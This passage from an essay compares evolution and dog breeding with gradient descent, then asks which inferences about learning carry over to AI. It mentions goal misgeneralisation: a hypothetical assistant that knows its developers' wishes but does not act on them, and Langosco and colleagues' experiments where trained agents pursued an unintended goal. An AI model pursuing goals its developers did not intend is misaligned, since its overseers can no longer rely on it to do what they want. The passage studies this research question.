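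*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison, because breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and what to reward. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, though the essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better. It also notes that language models can represent what their developers want, which a dog's genome cannot. But a model may not act on what it knows its developers want, as Shah and colleagues' hypothetical restaurant-booking assistant illustrates.

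### Which inferences survive

The conditions that favour learning in animals also favour it in artificial agents, because they follow from arithmetic that does not depend on genes or brains. An adaptive policy should do better when environments differ and each one stays stable long enough for the agent to learn it. Where conditions never change, or change too fast to learn, a fixed policy uses fewer resources.

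An agent with an inner loop may not cope with new places as well as an animal does, because animals also have innate wiring, bodies that suit their surroundings, and often parents. The monkeys and mice are good evidence that slow learning can produce fast learning, but they faced new examples of a problem they already knew.

The human case shows that selection for one thing can produce a learner that wants something else, but we can't infer from it how likely this is in AI or how sudden the change would be. Langosco and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about AI because the researchers could vary the training and measure the result. Their remedy, moving the coin in a few training levels, has no equivalent in human evolution.

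The genome's small size suggests that an outer loop with little room to store answers will find ways of learning that work more widely, a hypothesis developers can test. MetaGenRL's small update rule fits this, since it transferred to an unfamiliar robot where RL² failed, but it did poorly on the lunar lander, so a small rule doesn't always work well.
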